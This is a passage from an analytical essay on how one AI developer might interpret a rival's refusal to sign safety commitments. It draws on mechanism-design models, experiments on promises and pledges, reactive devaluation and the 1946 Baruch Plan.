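If Rusk gives a reason for refusing, Pell can test it by removing the obstacle and asking again. The worse terms drew 74 refusals, 42 from cautious rivals and 32 from racing ones. Suppose secrecy was the real obstacle for 30 of the cautious rivals, and Pell now lets the testers work on Rusk's own premises. Those 30 sign, along with perhaps 2 racing rivals that no longer have an excuse. That leaves 12 cautious rivals and 30 racing ones, so a second refusal raises the estimated chance that Rusk is racing from 43 to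 71 percent. Pell would have learned almost nothing by sending the same letter again, because whatever made Rusk refuse would not have changed.

Rusk can also make its refusals easier to interpret by committing in advance to rules for how it will answer. In Boleslavsky and Shadmehr's main example, an organisation decides whether to uphold or dismiss complaints. Outsiders see the decision but none of the details, and they retaliate if they think it has dismissed a valid complaint. Without binding rules, the organisation dismisses everything, so outsiders learn nothing from a dismissal. If valid complaints are neither too common nor too rare, it does better by committing to uphold some of them. A dismissal is then evidence that the complaint was invalid, and outsiders stop retaliating. Rusk might similarly publish the conditions under which it will sign any testing agreement. It could then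 refuse terms from Pell that broke those conditions without arousing much suspicion, but would find it hard to excuse refusing terms that met them.

### When a refusal changes what others do

So far the refusal cost has been a fixed number, but part of it depends on Pell, which may change its own plans because of what it infers from the refusal. *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (Cramton and Palfrey 1990; journal version 1995) analyses this effect. In its model, an outsider with no private information proposes an agreement, and the players vote on it simultaneously. If everyone votes yes, the agreement binds them all. If even one player vetoes it, they compete as before, except that the others may have learned something about the player who vetoed.

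Cramton and Palfrey thought it implausible that players learn nothing from a veto, as economists had usually assumed. They argued that the other players should look for a group of types that would gain by vetoing if everyone believed the veto came from that group, while every type outside the group would still prefer the agreement. They call this group a credible veto set. Pell can apply the same test by asking which kinds of rival would benefit from refusing, given what Pell would then believe and do.

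The main example is a cartel of two firms, each of which knows its own production cost but not the other's. Under the agreement, the firm with the lower cost produces everything and the two share the revenue. If nobody learned anything from a veto, every type of firm would sign, since even the firm with the least to gain would expect a profit of 0.0999 from the cartel and 0.093 from competing. But a low-cost firm can profit by vetoing, because its competitor infers that it has low costs, expects it to produce a lot, and cuts its own output, which leaves more of the market to the vetoer. A high-cost firm still does better in the cartel, so it has no reason to veto. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the firms that gain from a veto, called the credible veto set, are those with costs up to 0.444, so not every type of firm would sign.

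A firm may also accept a proposal it dislikes because of what its competitor would infer from a veto. Suppose the proposal requires any firm that produces to make at least some small minimum quantity. A high-cost firm would rather produce less than that. But if it vetoed the rule, its competitor would infer that its costs were high and expand, and the veto would no longer be profitable. Every firm therefore signs, including some that would have been better off if nobody had proposed the rule, so acceptance in this case doesn't show that a firm favors it.

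Cramton and Palfrey find the same contrast outside markets. A defendant who rejects a settlement may look innocent, which makes the plaintiff less likely to go to court and gives the defendant more reason to reject. A seller who rejects a proposed trading procedure may seem to want a very high price. This makes the buyer less willing to pay for arbitration, so the seller has less reason to reject the procedure.

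For Pell and Rusk, the effect depends on how Pell would respond to a rival that looked strong. If Rusk's refusal convinced Pell that Rusk was too far ahead to catch, Pell might stop trying, as the competitor in the cartel example cuts its output. Suppose this gained Rusk 1 and refusing had no other consequences. Even a cautious Rusk would then refuse terms that would lose it 4. If Pell would instead speed up, refusing would hurt Rusk, and it might sign terms it disliked.

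An expectation about what refusals mean can also make itself true. Take terms that cost 5, plus another 1.5 for a cautious Rusk with secrets to protect:

- If observers regard many refusals as innocent, refusing costs Rusk 2. A secretive but cautious Rusk refuses, since 4 + 2 is less than 6.5. Many refusals are then innocent, as the observers thought.
- If observers take every refusal as a sign of racing, refusing costs Rusk 3. A secretive but cautious Rusk now signs, since 4 + 3 is more than 6.5. A racing Rusk still refuses, since 1 + 3 is less than 5, so the observers are again right.

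Cramton and Palfrey allow for this possibility, noting that more than one credible veto set may explain the same veto. Pell therefore needs to know both what Rusk wants and how Rusk expects others to interpret a refusal.

Their result about the cartel also depends on how strictly they limit what players may believe. A weaker rule, the intuitive criterion, lets players believe that the veto came from any type that could gain by it, which in the cartel means any firm with a cost up to 0.562. If the competitor assumes that the vetoer is at the top of that range, it doesn't cut its output enough to reward a veto, and the cartel survives. Cramton and Palfrey reject this rule because the firms that players suspect of vetoing would then differ from the firms that gain by vetoing.

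Cramton and Palfrey asked which agreements everyone would sign. In *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism* (2011), Celik and Peters showed that some outcomes are possible only if the designer expects certain players to refuse. In their example, everyone knows that an established firm has a unit cost of 0.7. A possible entrant has a cost of either 0.65 or 1, both equally likely, and only the entrant knows which. Under the proposed contract, the entrant pays the established firm about 0.0069 to stay out and gets the whole market. A low-cost entrant accepts. A high-cost entrant refuses because it can't produce at a profit, and the established firm then has the market to itself.

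The established firm's expected profit under this arrangement is 0.014722. It would make slightly more, 0.014745, by refusing and competing without knowing the entrant's cost. But the entrant's answer reveals its cost, and a low-cost entrant produces more once it knows that its competitor has this information. The established firm's expected profit if it refuses therefore also falls to 0.014722, so it is willing to sign. The two profit figures differ by less than 0.2%, so the example shows that the effect exists but doesn't suggest that it is large.

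In this example the weaker firm refuses because the contract offers it nothing, whereas in Cramton and Palfrey's cartel the stronger firm refuses. So a refusal may indicate strength or weakness, depending on the terms, and Pell has to work out which it would indicate in response to its own letter. Celik and Peters also mention Ford's refusal to participate fully in the American car industry bailout, and cite a model by Philippon and Skreta in which a firm that turns down a bailout signals confidence in its own assets. A developer that turns down a joint safety programme might likewise be signaling confidence in its own precautions.

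A designer who wants everyone to sign needs a way to make refusing less attractive. *Persuading to participate* (Balzer and Schneider, 2021) studies firms that can agree on a technical standard through a standards organisation. If any firm vetoes, the firms fight a standards war and the market chooses the standard. The best arrangement can involve some vetoes, but firms can deter them if they can publicly release part of their private information.

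Balzer and Schneider (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment*, turned this idea into a general method:

1. Each player gives private information to someone who will hold it for a while, such as a lawyer, or a journalist who needs time to check it.
2. The players decide whether to sign or veto.
3. If everyone signs, the information stays secret. If someone vetoes, a blurred version of what the others disclosed becomes public before the players compete.

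In Celik and Peters's example, the entrant could leave its cost with a lawyer, who would publish it if the established firm refused. The established firm would then expect the same reduced profit from refusing as before, so it would sign. The high-cost entrant could sign too, under a contract that required it to produce nothing. A partly random disclosure would lower the established firm's profit from refusing slightly further, to 0.014688. The threat is credible because a firm can't commit itself to ignoring useful information.

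With this method, a designer can replace any arrangement that relies on vetoes with one that everybody signs, as long as the range of possible agreements is wide enough. In the 2021 model, where the offers had fixed shares, the threat made full participation possible in more cases but couldn't guarantee it. The method also needs a reliable holder of the information, because if the journalist can decide what to publish after hearing from the firms, the announcement becomes cheap talk and the general result fails.

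If Rusk would accept the offer whatever its type, Pell can learn that type only from what Rusk does or reports under the agreement. This is fine if Pell only wants restraint. Rusk may also learn nothing about Pell from the offer. Balzer and Schneider show that when this threat is available, a proposer with private information loses nothing by making the same offer whatever its type.

All of these models also assume that an agreement binds whoever signs it. Pell's letter is not binding, so a racing Rusk might sign it even if it would have vetoed a binding version.

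### How conditional commitments change the answer

One innocent reason to refuse is the fear of holding back alone. Suppose, as before, that a cautious Rusk loses 4 by complying with the terms and 2 by refusing them, but it thinks Pell will keep its word only with probability p. If Rusk had to comply whatever Pell did, its average benefit would be 4p, and it would sign only if 4p + 2 were greater than 4, which requires p to be above one half. A conditional commitment releases Rusk if Pell breaks its promise, so Rusk's average loss from complying falls to 4p. It always signs, because 4p + 2 is greater than 4p. Distrust of Pell no longer explains a refusal, so a refusal becomes stronger evidence that Rusk is racing.

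This assumes that Rusk would find out immediately if Pell cheated. If it took six months, Rusk would have held back for six months for nothing, and some of the fear would return. AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety commitments, recommends conditional commitments for steps that would hurt a company and be ineffective if it took them alone. It says the company should also explain how it could be assured that the others would take the same steps. Observers can test such an explanation. If Rusk says that it will delay once an independent auditor has confirmed Pell's delay, Pell can hire the auditor. If Rusk says only that it would join if everyone else did, it can always claim that it isn't yet sure of them.

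Conditional terms are also easier for a racing Rusk to sign. It gains 1 and loses 4 from mutual restraint, a net loss of 3 if the commitment takes effect. If it puts the probability of that at p, it loses 3p on average by signing and 2 by refusing, so it signs whenever p is below two thirds. It would refuse an unconditional version of the same terms. In the extreme case, a developer loses nothing by promising to stop once every other developer in the world has stopped, if one of them is certain to refuse.

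The order of signatures therefore affects what they reveal. If nine of ten developers have signed and Rusk is the tenth, its signature would bring the commitment into force, so a Rusk that intends to race has to choose between losing 3 and losing 2. If Rusk signs first and expects another developer to refuse, its signature is weak evidence of caution. Pell could make early signatures more informative by letting the commitment take effect once most developers have signed, although signatories would then have to accept that some rivals could still race.

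A rival that writes its own conditions may reveal more than one that only says yes or no. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, study players who can all make commitments that depend on one another's commitments, but who can't enforce punishments if cooperation breaks down. Balzer and Schneider explain that this arrangement avoids the need for vetoes because players disclose information through the commitments they propose, but that these disclosures can sometimes give players a reason to misrepresent themselves. A counteroffer from Rusk could likewise reveal its intentions or misrepresent them. If Rusk accepts outside testing but asks for a different laboratory, that condition is consistent with a worry about secrecy. If it asks for a start date just after its own release, Pell has reason to suspect that Rusk wants the commitment to bind only Pell.

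### Developers that refuse openly

A rival that intends to race might prefer to refuse a safety commitment openly if breaking it would bring a penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models AI developers that race in pairs for a large prize. Safe developers take precautions at every step. Unsafe developers skip them, which in the main simulations makes them 1.5 times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out their gains. The developers try different strategies, and those that do badly tend to copy those that do well. They don't reason about each other's beliefs.

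Without commitments, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster, r, for a developer that always skips precautions. Two unsafe developers earn prizes 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones but keep them only with probability 1 − r. The pair therefore does better by being unsafe if 1.5(1 − r) is greater than 1, that is, if r is below about 33 percent. Between about 33 and 78 percent, the developers face a dilemma like the one in Skyrms's tables. The pair would do better by being safe, but unsafe behaviour still spreads because an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the prize. Above about 78 percent, safe behaviour spreads without any agreement.

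Han and colleagues then let each pair make a safety commitment before the race, at a small cost to those that offer it. It takes effect only if both developers agree, and it allows a developer that kept its promise to punish one that cheated by slowing it down. There are five strategies:

| Strategy | Signs? | If both have signed | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe signer | Yes | Acts safely | Acts unsafely |
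| Punishing signer | Yes | Acts safely and punishes cheats | Acts unsafely |
| Cheat | Yes | Acts unsafely | Acts unsafely |
| Open refuser | No | – | Acts unsafely |
| Safe refuser | No | – | Acts safely |

Open refusers become the most common when the risk is low. In the lower part of the dilemma range, punishing signers do. They act safely with each other but skip precautions when competing with anyone who won't sign, so an open refuser can't exploit them. At higher risk, safe refusers become the most common, because precautions are then in a developer's own interest, and one that plans to take them anyway can avoid the cost of committing.

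In this model, developers that refuse tend to race when risk is low and act cautiously when it is high. Before interpreting Rusk's refusal, Pell should consider how dangerous Rusk thinks the technology is. However, the high-risk result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. In a variant where developers willing to sign act safely even without an agreement, signers are the most common type at high risk.

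What a signature reveals about a rival depends on how cheating is punished. If a developer can punish cheats with little harm to itself, few cheats survive and signing is good evidence of safe behaviour. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers sign and then break their word. Han and colleagues find similar overall results when an outside institution does the punishing.

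Racing developers can be open about racing in this model because refusing brings no penalty, although they do lose the other side's restraint. If regulators or the public also punished refusal, these developers would have a reason to sign and cheat, as in the screening example, where a penalty of 5 for refusing makes a racing Rusk sign. Pell would then see more signatures but know less about who was racing. *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation* (2013) gives another reason not to punish refusal. In its model of contributions to a shared good, punishment establishes cooperation more easily, and under a much wider range of conditions, when players can opt out than when everyone has to take part.

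Han and colleagues treat open refusal as a good outcome when the risk of disaster is low, because developers as a group then earn more by going faster. They argue that punishing every unsafe developer in those conditions, whether or not it had signed a commitment, would suppress useful innovation. But in their model, a disaster destroys only the gains of the developer that took the risk. If it also harmed the public, or ended both firms' profits as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, open refusal would be harmless only at lower levels of risk.

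## Experiments on promises, pledges and rivals' offers

Aumann thought that the other side would learn nothing from a nonbinding promise to cooperate, while Farrell and Rabin suspected that such promises would often lead to cooperation anyway. In laboratory experiments, researchers set the payoffs, record each promise and check whether the player keeps it.

### Whether promises predict actions

Charness recruited 252 people, nearly all undergraduates, at a university in Barcelona. They played ten rounds with anonymous, changing partners. In the main treatment, one player in each pair indicated their intended move on a slip of paper, and then both players chose. Charness used three versions of the stag hunt, one with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. In the mildest version, cooperating paid only if a player was at least two-thirds sure that their partner would cooperate. In Aumann's version,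 the player had to be at least seven-eighths sure. Behaviour hardly differed between the versions, so the table combines them.

| Treatment | Senders who promised to cooperate | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 2% |

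These students behaved as Farrell and Rabin predicted. In the stag hunt, messages that should be empty by Aumann's argument raised successful cooperation from 16 to 86 percent. The written slip didn't bind anyone by itself, since senders in the prisoner's dilemma promised to cooperate 71 times and did so only 7 times. A sender in the stag hunt who expects the partner to believe the promise does best by keeping it, whereas breaking it always earns more in the prisoner's dilemma.

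Pell would learn little from a promise, because players in both games made it. Suppose that cautious rivals promise as often as the stag hunt players did, and racing rivals as often as the prisoner's dilemma players. If Pell starts with a 40 percent estimate that Rusk is racing, a promise lowers it only to about 36 percent. The students knew which game they were in, so they could tell when to trust a promise. Pell doesn't know which game Rusk is playing and hoped to learn that from the promise.

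Cooperation also depended on the order of events, falling to 38 percent when senders had to choose their move before writing the message and receivers knew this. Farrell had predicted in 1988 that Aumann's argument would be stronger in this case. Similarly, Rusk's assurances deserve less trust if it has already bought the chips and scheduled the training run than if it is still deciding. Even when senders had to choose first, 32 of the 33 who said they had defected were telling the truth.

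*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports a much less encouraging result from a test in Manchester. The 160 paid volunteers played ten rounds by computer, with a new opponent each round. In the treatments with messages, both players announced their intentions at the same time. One game had Aumann's structure. In the comparison game, a defector got the same payoff whatever the other player did, and so had no reason to mislead them.

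| | Comparison game | Aumann's structure |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, no messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both cooperated, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Both cooperated after both had promised to | 93% | 25% |

Players promised to cooperate about equally often in the two games, but in Aumann's they broke their agreements three times out of four. After a mutual promise, each player cooperated only about half the time, while cooperating is the better choice only if the other player does so more than seven-eighths of the time. The most profitable strategy was to promise cooperation and then defect.

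Charness ran the Manchester payoffs in Barcelona, with one player sending the message, and both players cooperated in 101 of 120 pairings, so different payoffs don't explain the gap between Barcelona and Manchester. Charness suggests three other explanations: promises may be harder to interpret when both sides make them at once, handwriting may be more credible than a computer message, and the two groups of students may have expected different things of the other player. There is some evidence against the first two. In earlier experiments with the comparison game, Cooper and colleagues found that messages from both players worked better than messages from one. Computer messages worked well in Manchester when nobody had a reason to mislead.

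Differing expectations are a plausible cause because small differences in expectations can determine whether players in these games cooperate. Players who are 90 percent sure of each other will keep cooperating, while players who are 80 percent sure will stop. In Barcelona, Charness divided the students who chose their move before writing their message into six groups with identical rules. The share of promises that led to cooperation ranged from 7 to 100 percent across the groups. Two industries could have the same incentives and still differ this much in how far a promise can be trusted.

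Clark and colleagues also tried a game in which players had a positive reason to be honest. Players announced cooperation only about half the time, apparently because mutual cooperation earned them 1,000 points and the safe outcome already earned them 900. Believable talk did little good when many players didn't think the extra 100 points were worth pursuing. A rival that doesn't propose restraint may likewise be fairly content with things as they are.

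### Wording, prompting and teams

A student who breaks a promise in these experiments loses little money and no reputation. Contestants on the British television show *Golden Balls* had more at stake. In the final, two contestants talked briefly, then each secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot that averaged more than $20,000. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. The game is close to a prisoner's dilemma, except that a contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing whether they split or steal.

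Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019), in *Malleable Lies*, classified what the finalists told each other. Their idea was that people dislike lying and so, if they plan to steal, prefer words that they can later defend as true. A finalist who declares "I came to split" can claim to have had a change of heart. An earlier version of the study, in Turmunkh (2017), *Ambiguity in Social Dilemmas*, gives these estimates, which hold after allowing for the contestants' age, sex and education and the size of the jackpot:

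| Statement | Example | Change in the chance of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain promise | "I will split" | +22 percentage points |
| Unconditional hint | "I want to split" | +12 percentage points |
| Conditional statement | "I will split if you split" | No predictive power |

The number of statements a contestant made didn't predict the contestant's choice. The listeners may have missed the signal, since an earlier analysis of the show found little evidence that players took their opponent's promise into account.

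The result for conditional statements may not count against conditional commitments between developers, which in theory make a refusal easier to interpret. The finalists chose simultaneously, so neither could check the condition before acting, and one who stole could always claim to have expected the other to steal. Developers can avoid this by naming a condition that both can observe before acting, such as an auditor's report.

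Whether a promise was volunteered or requested may also matter. *Golden Balls* contestants talked freely, but on another game show the presenter sometimes asked players outright what they would do. *Promises and cooperation* (2010) found that the 40 percent of players who volunteered a promise to cooperate were 50 percentage points more likely to do so than those who volunteered none. Promises made in answer to the presenter's question did not predict whether players cooperated. Pell asks Rusk a similar question in his letter. If this result carries over, a bare "yes" from Rusk is weaker evidence than a pledge he had made before anyone asked.

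Both shows, like the student experiments, tested individuals, whereas companies and governments decide in groups. *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver* (Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) compared individuals with groups at Ohio State University. The first player could take a safe $5 or trust the second, who could then cooperate or leave the first with nothing. Even if the second player cooperated, chance could leave the first with nothing, so a betrayal was impossible to prove. Some second players could send a message beforehand. In one treatment each player was a single student, and in another each was a pair of students who discussed every decision in a private chat.

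Individuals made clear promises to cooperate 57 percent of the time, and teams did so 56 percent of the time. Individuals kept 60 percent of those promises, but teams kept 27 percent. That was little better than the 21 percent of teams that cooperated when no messages were possible. Even so, the share of teams on the receiving end that took the risk of trusting rose from 30 to 53 percent.

Nielsen and colleagues tested whether team members broke promises for their partner's sake by having one member decide alone while a silent partner received the same payment. These deciders cooperated more than individuals did, so the discussion itself seems to have weakened the promise, perhaps because teammates helped each other justify breaking it. A company's board differs from two anonymous students because it has lawyers, minutes and a reputation to protect. But the experiment is still a reason for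 Pell not to treat a warm conversation with Rusk's chief executive as a forecast of what Rusk's management will decide together.

### What pledges reveal about later contributions

Unlike a promise to cooperate, which is all or nothing, a pledge can be large or small. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) designed a game to resemble the Paris Agreement on climate change, under which countries choose their own targets and others review them. The players were 195 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of five.

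Each player had 5 chips worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. Each extra chip in that range cut the risk by 2 percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to each player. A player who contributed a €1 chip got back only €0.45, while the group gained €2.25 in total.

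The game had three steps:

1. Each player proposed a target for the group, and the middle proposal became the target.
2. Each player announced a pledge, which wasn't binding.
3. The players contributed in two stages, and everyone could see the first-stage contributions before the second began.

In three of the four treatments, the players also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the end.

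On average, pledges fell short of the targets and contributions fell short of the pledges. With one exception, players who pledged little gave little. Players who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes very little. A low pledge was therefore good evidence of a low contribution, but a high pledge was a poor guide to what a player would give. This resembles the case in which public pressure makes nearly every rival sign, so Pell learns much only from the rare refusal.

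Barrett and Dannenberg compared the 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips with the 6 that contributed 50 or fewer:

| Average | At least 75 chips | 50 chips or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Group target | 93.6 | 85.3 |
| Total pledged | 91.4 | 74.5 |
| First-stage contribution per player | 12.6 | 5.8 |

The targets barely distinguished the groups, the pledges did somewhat better, and early contributions did best. Part of the difference in early contributions is automatic, because first-stage chips count towards the total. But players who saw others giving almost nothing in the first stage also cut their own contributions in the second, and one or two such free riders were usually enough to ruin a group's chances.

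Players' expectations of others mattered more than their own pledges. Each additional chip a player expected from the others was associated with that player contributing about 0.8 more chips, compared with only 0.3 more for each additional chip the player had pledged. So a rival that contributes little may be a cautious player that no longer trusts the others to contribute. Pell would need to know what Rusk expected from others before treating a small contribution as a sign that Rusk was racing.

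The players seem to have understood how little a pledge was worth. Before anyone had contributed, they gave better grades to players who had pledged more. Between the two stages, their grades depended on contributions, not pledges. At the end, among players who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more got worse grades because they had fallen further short of their pledges.

Grading led players to propose more ambitious targets, but it had less effect on what they gave. Contributions were 19 percent higher with grading at the end than with none, a difference that could be due to chance. *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021), a later laboratory test, found that pledge and review didn't improve cooperation.

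Cherry and colleagues also found that starting with an easier form of cooperation didn't build greater trust, which is a reason for caution about Schelling's advice to start small. Pell's two-week delay to a minor model might limit Pell's losses without revealing anything about Rusk, because a racing rival could easily agree to it too.

In all these designs, a player's pledge covers only that player. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed in 2014 that countries should instead negotiate one commitment for everybody, such as a single carbon price. According to *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022), the claim is that a uniform commitment would achieve more ambitious climate action than individual ones. The payoffs in the Magdeburg experiment show why this might be true. A selfish player loses €0.55 by giving up one more €1 chip alone.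 If a binding rule makes all five players give up one more, the same player gives up €1 and gets back €2.25, and so should vote for the rule.

*Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants negotiated contributions to a shared good. The participants differed in what they gained and lost by cooperating. Some made individual commitments, some negotiated one uniform commitment, and others negotiated a common commitment tailored to each party's circumstances. The uniform commitment produced the most cooperation whether or not the experimenters enforced it. Enforcement also increased cooperation most in that group.

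However, a design that gets more cooperation may reveal less about the players. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a racing developer does better if both sides hold back than if both race. It would therefore support an enforced limit on both sides, even though it would break an unenforced one. If Rusk proposes a strict common limit, Pell learns that Rusk would rather both held back than both raced. Pell needs other evidence to learn whether Rusk would hold back without enforcement.

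### How people judge a rival's offer

Pell's terms may also look worse to Rusk simply because they come from Pell. Psychologists call it reactive devaluation when people value a proposal less because an adversary offers it. Stillinger, Ross and colleagues described the best-known demonstration in a 1991 manuscript, *The "Reactive Devaluation" Barrier to Conflict Resolution*. During the Cold War, they asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons, keeping the plan the same but varying its supposed author.

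| Supposed author | Thought the plan was even-handed or favoured the United States |
|---|---|
| President Reagan | 90% |
| Neutral policy analysts | 80% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader | 44% |

Most of the drop came from attaching the adversary's name, since the proposal was received almost as well when attributed to analysts as when attributed to Reagan. The same research group found a similar effect among Stanford students who wanted the university to sell its investments linked to apartheid South Africa. The students thought less of a compromise once they believed the university was about to adopt it.

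In *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) asked Israeli Jews to rate a real plan from an ongoing conflict. Participants rated the plan, which their own government had written and offered, less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians.

Devaluing a rival's offer can be rational. A pedestrian who can't work out what a missile treaty would do may reasonably assume that Gorbachev wouldn't propose one that hurt the Soviet Union. Yoder's argument that aggressive states also sign agreements that favour them supports the same caution. But inferring that a proposal is bad for the responder because it is good for the proposer is wrong when both sides would gain. The cause of devaluation matters less to Pell than its effect, since a cautious Rusk may refuse terms from Pell that it would have accepted from someone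 else.

In the earlier example of 100 possible rivals, a refusal raised Pell's estimate that Rusk was racing from 40 to 64 percent. Now suppose that half of the rivals that would have signed refuse because the letter came from Pell. Refusals by cautious rivals rise from 18 to 39, and refusals by racing rivals rise from 32 to 36. A refusal then raises the estimate only to 48 percent, so Pell learns little from it. If Pell overlooks this effect, it will still estimate 64 percent and treat Rusk as more dangerous than the evidence warrants.

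Pell can test for devaluation by asking a neutral laboratory or standards body to propose the same terms. If Rusk accepts them, it was objecting to the proposer. Eighty percent of the pedestrians supported the analysts' plan, which suggests that a neutral proposer could help a good deal, although Rusk might guess where the terms came from.

Making the offer more costly may not overcome the problem. In the theory of costly signals, the receiver sees the cost and correctly infers the sender's intentions. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, questioned this with two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Costly signals of reassurance had the most effect on the people who needed reassuring least, while people already suspicious of Iran tended to discount them, so opinions moved further apart. If Rusk's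 managers differ in the same way, a costly offer from Pell might persuade only those who already trusted it.

### From students and voters to executives and diplomats

Across these experiments, unwelcome statements were more reliable than welcome ones. Barcelona students who admitted defecting had nearly always done so, and Magdeburg students who pledged little nearly always gave little. Generous statements were more informative when they were plain and unprompted, and early contributions were more informative still. Executives may follow the same pattern because they share the incentive behind it. Players who plan to race gain by sounding cautious, but cautious players seldom have a reason to pretend they will race. The exception is a developer that exaggerates its speed to impress investors.

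The percentages themselves are much less likely to carry over. Most of the players were anonymous, knew the payoffs and would never deal with each other again. Pell and Rusk will meet again and have reputations to lose, which should make them keep more promises than the students did. But they also decide in groups, and the Ohio State experiment suggests that groups keep fewer promises. These studies don't show which effect is larger.

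Contestants on *Golden Balls* cooperated at similar rates over most of the range of jackpots, and were more cooperative only when the jackpot was very small. This weakens the objection that payments in experiments are too small. But contestants risked only their own prize money, and no experiment has reproduced the responsibility of a government that may endanger its citizens by trusting the wrong rival.

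The attitude studies have a different limitation, because they asked members of the public to judge proposals that officials would normally handle. Diplomats can study the terms, question the other side and learn who drafted a plan, so they may devalue a rival's offer less than members of the public would. But they still have to defend any agreement at home, and if voters dislike a treaty because of who wrote it, a government may refuse it even though its negotiators think the terms are fair.

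## Arms control proposals that were refused, and some that were accepted

Historians can now read some of the private papers behind past arms control offers and compare what officials said in public with what they expected. Of the four American offers below, the Soviet Union refused three: the Baruch Plan in 1946, Open Skies in 1955 and the zero option in 1981, although the core of the zero option became a treaty six years later. Britain and Japan accepted the fourth, the naval cuts proposed in 1921.

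Governments sometimes made offers they hoped would be refused. In *The Politics of Disarmament*, Spanier and Nogee (1962) called a clause a "joker" if the proposer included it because the other side was bound to reject it. The rest of the plan appeals to the public, so the proposer can blame its rival for the failure. The refusal is then worthless as evidence of the rival's intentions, since the rival would refuse whether its intentions were peaceful or hostile.

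It is hard to recognise a joker from its wording, since a government might demand strict inspections either to catch cheats or to provoke a refusal. Seeking an advantage doesn't make an offer insincere either. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims, which are disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that policymakers have tended to pursue several at once. To explain a refusal, historians need evidence from outside the proposal:

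| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The proposer wanted a refusal | The proposer's officials expected one, or they retreat when the rival begins to accept |
| The responder was racing | The responder had already decided to build the weapon, and still refuses when the proposer meets its objections |
| Inspection threatened the responder's secrets | The responder accepts inspections that reveal less, or limits that others can check from outside |
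| The terms favoured the proposer | The responder offers the same restraint in a different order or in different amounts |

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In early 1946, only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power agency, proposed giving up the bombs in stages. A United Nations authority would own every uranium mine and run every dangerous atomic plant in the world. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee relied on openness and cooperation to enforce the plan rather than immediate punishment. President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch, who made the American proposal harsher, to present it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission.

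Baruch's speech of 14 June, reprinted in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), together with the plan's insistence on an early survey, implied this order of events:

1. Countries create the authority and agree on swift punishment for violators, which no country can veto.
2. The authority surveys uranium and thorium supplies everywhere, including in the Soviet Union, and sets up its controls.
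3. Once the controls are working, the United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and work out controls afterwards. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

Each side was asking the other to give up its main advantage first. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the American position to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards: American ignorance of their atomic research and of their uranium. The United States, he said, wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have taken the survey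 results and abandoned the plan without losing much.

The Americans behind the offer differed in how sincere they were. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the drafters of the original plan believed it could work. Baruch was at best weakly committed. He and his associates thought the plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no deal to further concessions because they expected to stay ahead for decades. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, but they tested one in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope and was negotiating only for propaganda.

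Baruch's insistence on abolishing the veto looks like a joker. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. So the clause gave the United States very little, and the Soviet Union was determined to resist it. At least one historian thinks Baruch designed the whole plan as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe put more weight on confusion. In their account, Baruch misjudged how much the veto mattered and then couldn't compromise, because he had told the American public that abolishing it was essential. A clause can therefore work as a joker even if nobody intended it as one.

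Gromyko's plan is a stronger candidate. Historians believe the Soviet government didn't expect the United States to accept it, and proposed it for propaganda and perhaps also to learn more about the American programme.

In public, the Soviets objected to the order of the steps. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process. Privately, a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice. Stalin opposed admitting any foreign inspectors. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had started a crash programme to build a bomb, which is the best evidence that the Soviet Union was racing.

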